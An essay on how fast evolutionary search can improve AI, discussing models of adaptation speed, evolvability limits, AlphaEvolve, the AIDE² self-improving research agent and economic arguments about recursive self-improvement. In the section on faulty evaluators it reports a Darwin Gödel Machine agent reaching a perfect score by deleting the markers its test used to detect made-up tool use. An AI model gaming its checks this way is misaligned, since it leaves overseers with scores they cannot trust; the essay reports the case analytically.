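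## What sets the speed of evolutionary search

The minimal conditions for evolution do not include a speed. Elephants meet them, and so do RNA molecules that double every minute. But people who forecast AI progress from the idea that AI evolves often treat speed as part of what evolution is. Some expect AI to improve slowly, because evolution needed billions of years to produce intelligence. Others expect it to improve faster and faster, because evolution builds on its own products.

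### Evolution as a reason to expect slowness or acceleration

Animals evolve slowly because a generation can take years, mutations are mostly blind, and offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. People who run an evolutionary search can change all three, but they may also introduce delays that nature does not have, such as a test that needs 100 compute-hours for each program. How long a generation takes in a search therefore depends mainly on how long the tests take and how many machines can share them.

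The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the second inference. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), he argued that each stage of evolution produces better methods, which help create the next stage. He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and cited as evidence a series of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, that come at ever shorter intervals. One weakness is that people choose such milestones in hindsight and distinguish recent events more finely than ancient ones.

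A more basic problem is that many evolutionary searches slow down. Suppose a search starts with a string of 100 bits, 50 of which are wrong. Each attempt flips one random bit of the best string so far, and the search keeps the change if it helps. The first improvement takes two attempts on average, but the last takes 100, because only one bit in 100 is still wrong. The whole search takes about 450 attempts, and the last five bits account for half of them.

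Kurzweil could correctly reply that this search slows down because its mutation operator never improves. His argument therefore holds only if the products of a search make later searching more effective, and if that gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. An ordinary search run does not meet the first requirement, because its language model, evaluator and selection rule stay the same throughout.

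### Three ways to adapt

In a November 2026 paper, Lo and Zhao mathematically compare the speed of three kinds of adaptation, which they call Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on fixed behaviours. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also try out several variants of themselves and keep the best.

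Each individual in the model chooses between two actions, a and b. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and all individuals face the same state. In one state only the individuals that chose a reproduce, and in the other only those that chose b. A lineage's inherited behaviour, f, is the probability that its members choose a.

If the first state occurs with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other state occurred. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having a different behaviour its growth regret:

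regret = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Suppose the environment changes so that the best behaviour moves from f = 0.5 to f = 0.8. A lineage still at f = 0.5 has a regret of 0.8 ln(1.6) + 0.2 ln(0.4), or about 0.193. Its geometric average growth factor per generation is therefore about 18% lower than that of a lineage with the best behaviour.

When the change happens, a few individuals already have the new best behaviour and the rest have the old one. Under selection alone, neither group changes its behaviour, but the adapted group gradually takes over. Under inherited learning, the unadapted group also closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap to the new best behaviour in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, the unadapted group first produces n variants in each generation, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap. An evaluator picks the variant closest to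 the best behaviour, and learning then closes a fraction λ of the gap that remains.

Lo and Zhao measure speed by the long-run rate at which the whole population's regret shrinks. Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, and G is the average contribution of the search. On the easiest problems, where a single variant can close almost the entire gap, G = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The table gives the rates for such a problem with λ = 0.3 and four variants.

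| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Value per generation | Regret removed per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.39 | 32% |
| Selection and inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.71 | 51% |
| Selection, learning and search among variants | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 4.9 | Over 99% |

The factor of 2 appears because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the best behaviour, so halving the distance reduces regret to about a quarter.

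More variants always help in this model, but each adds less than the one before. On harder problems, the total gain is also limited. If a variant can close at most half of the gap, one variant adds 0.61 to the rate, and no number of variants can add more than 1.39. An agent that used resources on each variant would therefore stop adding them at some point. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, where a variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, the agent uses the least overall with nine variants on the easiest problem and three on a much harder one, because each variant achieves less on the harder problem.

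### When learning gets in the way of selection

The second row of the table does not contain Δ, although selection is still acting. As the unadapted group learns, it becomes more like the adapted group, which leaves less difference for selection to act on, so in the long run the speed depends only on learning.

Inherited learning can therefore lower the long-run rate. Under selection alone, the size of the unadapted group relative to the adapted group shrinks by an average factor of e^(−Δ) per generation, which is 0.82 in this example. Learning shrinks the remaining gap by a factor of 1 − λ. So learning gives a higher rate only if

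λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, λ has to be above about 0.18. If λ is 0.1, the long-run rate is 0.21, compared with 0.39 for selection alone.

Lo and Zhao's own simulations show the same effect. In their simulations, the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 is already adapted, and the threshold for λ is about 0.078. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the regret. Adding inherited learning cuts this to 22 generations when λ = 0.1, but raises it to 223 when λ = 0.01.

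Still, the long-run rate can be a poor guide to how soon a population becomes good enough. At λ = 0.05, below the threshold, the formulas imply that learning removes 99% of the regret in about 45 generations, far sooner than selection alone. Selection starts slowly because the adapted group is rare and has to multiply before it affects the average. It would overtake learning only after the regret had fallen by a factor of many trillions, which is more precision than almost any user would need.

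### What the model assumes

The "Darwinian" population in this comparison has no mutation, as Lo and Zhao state in a footnote. Selection can therefore only spread a behaviour that some individuals already have, and if nobody has it, the population never adapts. A real evolutionary search keeps producing new candidates, so the comparison does not show how much faster learning is than mutation and selection together.

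Selection is also weaker in the model than in most searches. The adapted group's advantage comes from the environment, so a rare type needs many generations to spread. In an evolutionary search, a programmer can score 10,000 candidates and make the best one the parent of the entire next generation.

Learning and variation, the other two mechanisms, always move behaviour in the right direction, an advantage that real systems lack. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that this is an assumption, and it accounts for much of the agents' speed. In the worked case, even one variant per generation raises the rate from 0.71 to 2.71, although the evaluator then has nothing to choose between. Choosing the best of four variants raises it by a further 2.17, so almost half of the benefit of search comes from the variation operator rather than selection.

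Search adds much less to the rate if most variants are useless. If only one variant in 100 moves the right way, and the evaluator keeps the current behaviour when none of the four does, the search adds about 0.08 to the rate instead of 4.2. Ordinary random mutations can easily be this unreliable, while a good language model may do much better. In this mathematical model, then, search is very fast if the variation operator is usually right.

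According to Lo and Zhao, Farmer and Belin predicted in their 1991 essay "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution" that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Evolution would then be far faster than in biology, because organisms would pass on acquired characteristics directly and new features would come from design instead of random variation.

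In Lo and Zhao's model, evolution is faster but its rate is constant, because the effectiveness of learning, the reach of each variant and the number of variants stay fixed. Their comparison therefore doesn't quantify the acceleration that Farmer and Belin anticipated, although they say it does. The population's gains in growth also get smaller each generation as it approaches a fixed best behaviour. Lo and Zhao accept that improved agents might become better at improving themselves, but they leave this feedback to future research.

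### Fast progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also prove a theorem about evaluators that reward the wrong behaviour. If search and learning both optimise for a mistaken target, agents approach it exactly as fast as they would have approached the right one, and producing more variants only speeds this up. Their measured regret falls towards zero, but their true regret settles at some positive value.

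In the example, suppose the best behaviour is 0.8 but the evaluator rewards 0.7. The agents' true regret falls from 0.193 to about 0.026 and stays there, so this evaluator helps even though it is faulty. If the evaluator rewards 0.99, their true regret rises to about 0.43, more than twice its starting value. A user who looked only at the evaluator's scores would see rapid improvement in both cases.

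In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because a separate group still has the right behaviour and the true environment determines who reproduces. When the target is 0.7, this correction is slow, with the population's regret halving about every 13 generations in the long run.

An ordinary evolutionary search has no such correction, because it chooses parents only by the evaluator's scores. Lo and Zhao describe an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect made-up tool use. Someone outside the search has to notice this kind of failure, and a faster search leaves them less time to do so.

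### What selection by score cannot find in time

The mistaken target is at least easy to approach, because each small step towards it improves the score. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2006) studies tasks where this is not so, and examines which mechanisms can evolve in a reasonable number of generations with a population of reasonable size.

In his theory, an organism responds to combinations of conditions, each of which is either on or off, and every combination has an ideal response. The organism's performance is its average score, where a response scores +1 if it matches the ideal and −1 if it does not. Mutation offers a limited number of variants, and selection can act only on improvements large enough to detect in a limited number of trials. A class of ideal responses is "evolvable" if, from any starting point, a population can get close to any member of the class without the resources it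 needs growing exponentially with the number of conditions.

Some simple rules pass this test, such as "respond when conditions 1 and 4 are both on". Valiant proves that rules of this type are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. The population can add, remove or swap one condition at a time, and at least one of these changes detectably improves performance until the rule is close to ideal.

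Parity rules fail the test. A parity rule responds when an odd number of the conditions in a chosen subset are on. With 20 conditions there are about a million such rules. Any two different rules agree on exactly half of all combinations of conditions, so every wrong rule has an average performance of zero, even if it differs from the right one by a single condition. Selection therefore can't favor one wrong rule over another, and the search can only find the right one by chance. Valiant's more general proof shows that no other way of representing the rules would help.

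Parity rules are nevertheless easy to learn from individual examples. Each example, with its correct response, gives one equation about which conditions matter, and a few more than 20 random examples are usually enough to work out which ones do. Valiant shows that everything evolvable in his sense is also learnable, so evolution is more limited than learning, because parity rules can be learned but not evolved.

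The difference comes from the information each method uses. In Valiant's theory, mutations depend only on the organism's present design, and selection depends only on its overall performance. He notes that evolutionary algorithms on computers don't have to follow these restrictions. A language model that receives the individual test cases could recognise a parity problem and solve the equations. The limit therefore applies to search that varies designs blindly and selects them by score, but not to systems such as GEPA, which give the variation operator details of each failure.

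Valiant's results describe how the resources a search needs grow as problems get larger, so they do not predict how long a particular search will take. With only ten conditions, for example, a search could try all 1,024 parity rules. But the results do undermine both forecasts about the speed of evolution, because the same kind of selection finds one rule quickly and has practically no chance of finding another of the same length.

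### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

The practical question for AI is whether evolutionary search can speed up AI development. AlphaEvolve's work on Google's computers is some of the best-known evidence that it can. Novikov and colleagues report several results, all from Google's own measurements.

AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still free, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity cannot be used. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

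AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it uses. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Using AlphaEvolve reduced the engineering time for this kind of work from months to days.

These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are small compared with the normal pace of progress in AI. A common estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of progress.

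The rest of a system also limits the benefit of improving one part. AlphaEvolve made the multiplication code 23% faster, but training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the code took up about 5% of training time. Even if the code had taken no time at all, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

This is a feedback loop, since a more efficient Gemini helps to produce the next version of AlphaEvolve. But Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say the loop takes months to complete. They do not report how much of the improvement the same language model would have found through independent attempts.

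### AIDE² and the improvement of research agents

A search can also target the agent that does the searching. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. In its inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle. In its outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system grades each rewritten agent on hidden tests, and any that beats the best grade so far becomes the starting point for later rewrites.

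In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, or about one every two hours. Seven of them set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tests. Two more runs produced two and four successful rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues used the same language model in the inner loop throughout and gave every version the same amount of money to spend on each task, so better models and larger budgets cannot explain these gains. The final agent also matched or beat the company's agent on four sets of tasks not used in selection, including one on weather forecasting.

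Several of the changes made the inner search more efficient. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into most prompts. The final agent pursued several strategies at once and used short summaries. Its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter on the four outside sets of tasks, so the same money could pay for more attempts.

The run also preserved a useless new rule. It was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the outside tests, they found that it had never changed a choice. The rule had spread along with useful changes.

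It is less clear how much of the improvement required selection over successive versions. Srikanth and colleagues did not compare the run with 99 independent rewrites of the first agent. Seven successes in a row from improved starting points suggest that building on earlier versions helped, but one very good rewrite of the original might have achieved much of the gain.

The run also showed no sign of acceleration, with five of its seven successes coming in the first half. This is not surprising, because the company's own agent wrote all the changes, and the improved agents had no part in improving their successors.

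Srikanth and colleagues tested that possibility in what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of the run do the rewriting in three new runs of 50 steps, and the company's agent do it in three others from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The improved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps and the company's agent in about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because results varied so much between runs. AIDE² is therefore evidence that a search can improve an agent at a fixed cost, but not that a search can keep improving itself.

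### Whether the feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for the whole AI industry. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. The argument applies whether or not the AI systems do research by evolutionary search.

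Their basic condition for accelerating progress is that the speed of improvement must grow by a larger proportion than efficiency does. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient. If further improvements then arrive three times as fast, the percentage growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If they arrive only one and a half times as fast, the growth rate falls, even though the AI systems are still helping.

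To estimate which case applies, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- how strongly algorithms respond to more research effort;
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI;
- how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They use a value of 1 for the first quantity, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use about 6.5 for the third, measuring capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The second quantity would then have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

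They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives a product of about 0.6, so they conclude that progress is not currently self-sustaining. They add that the 9% seems to be rising and that the condition might be met soon.

The conclusion is very sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure and the others unchanged, the first quantity becomes about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. AI companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents.

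Even if the condition held, the acceleration might be brief, because AI may improve some parts of the research process much more than others. If a process has two steps that each take 50 hours, making one of them ten times as fast reduces the total from 100 hours to 55, but making it a hundred times as fast reduces the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the slower step takes up most of the time.

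They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check. Evolutionary search also needs results that are easy to check, because it relies on an evaluator. It may therefore speed up the parts of AI research that are already moving fastest and leave the bottlenecks in place. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming equally better at other work.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring this feedback with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number is above 1 if small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

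### Doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticises forecasts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His main point is that these forecasts need very fast growth to continue for a long time, but fast growth often levels off. The world's population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

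Thorstad thinks ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving until 2014 only because companies invested far more in research, whose productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this problem, because it comes from the subject and not from the researchers. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, such as the time it takes to build chip factories.

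His argument that intelligence grows slowly compared with computing power is less convincing. He cites studies in which exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But whether that progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, because equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning. A player 400 points ahead has odds of about 10 to 1, and a player 800 points ahead has odds of about 100 to 1.

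Thorstad's other doubts fit well with Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, which includes diminishing returns and bottlenecks. These doubts weigh most heavily against growth over many orders of magnitude. They do not rule out a few years of acceleration, and Thorstad accepts that growth can be fast at a particular moment. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's inference, because past acceleration does not show that its causes will continue.

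### Separating selection from better models and more computing

Selection may have little to do with why evolutionary searches get faster from one year to the next. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer samples than FunSearch, but it also used stronger models, longer prompts and more computation per test.

Researchers can separate these causes by running the counterfactual test with both an older and a newer model on the same budget. The results might look like these invented success rates.

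| | Independent attempts | Evolutionary search | Gain from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Newer model | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The search procedure is the same in both rows, so the rise from 40% to 70% in the middle column comes from the newer model. Search contributes less with that model than with the older one. Repeating the measurements with a larger computing budget would show the effect of computing, which can raise the figures in both columns.

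None of the results from Google, Weco AI or the wider industry comes from a complete comparison of this kind. AIDE² comes closest, because Srikanth and colleagues kept the language models and the budget for each test fixed. The 9% figure for the industry mostly measures something other than evolutionary search, since a coding agent can make a researcher more productive by writing a program correctly at the first attempt, with no population and no selection.
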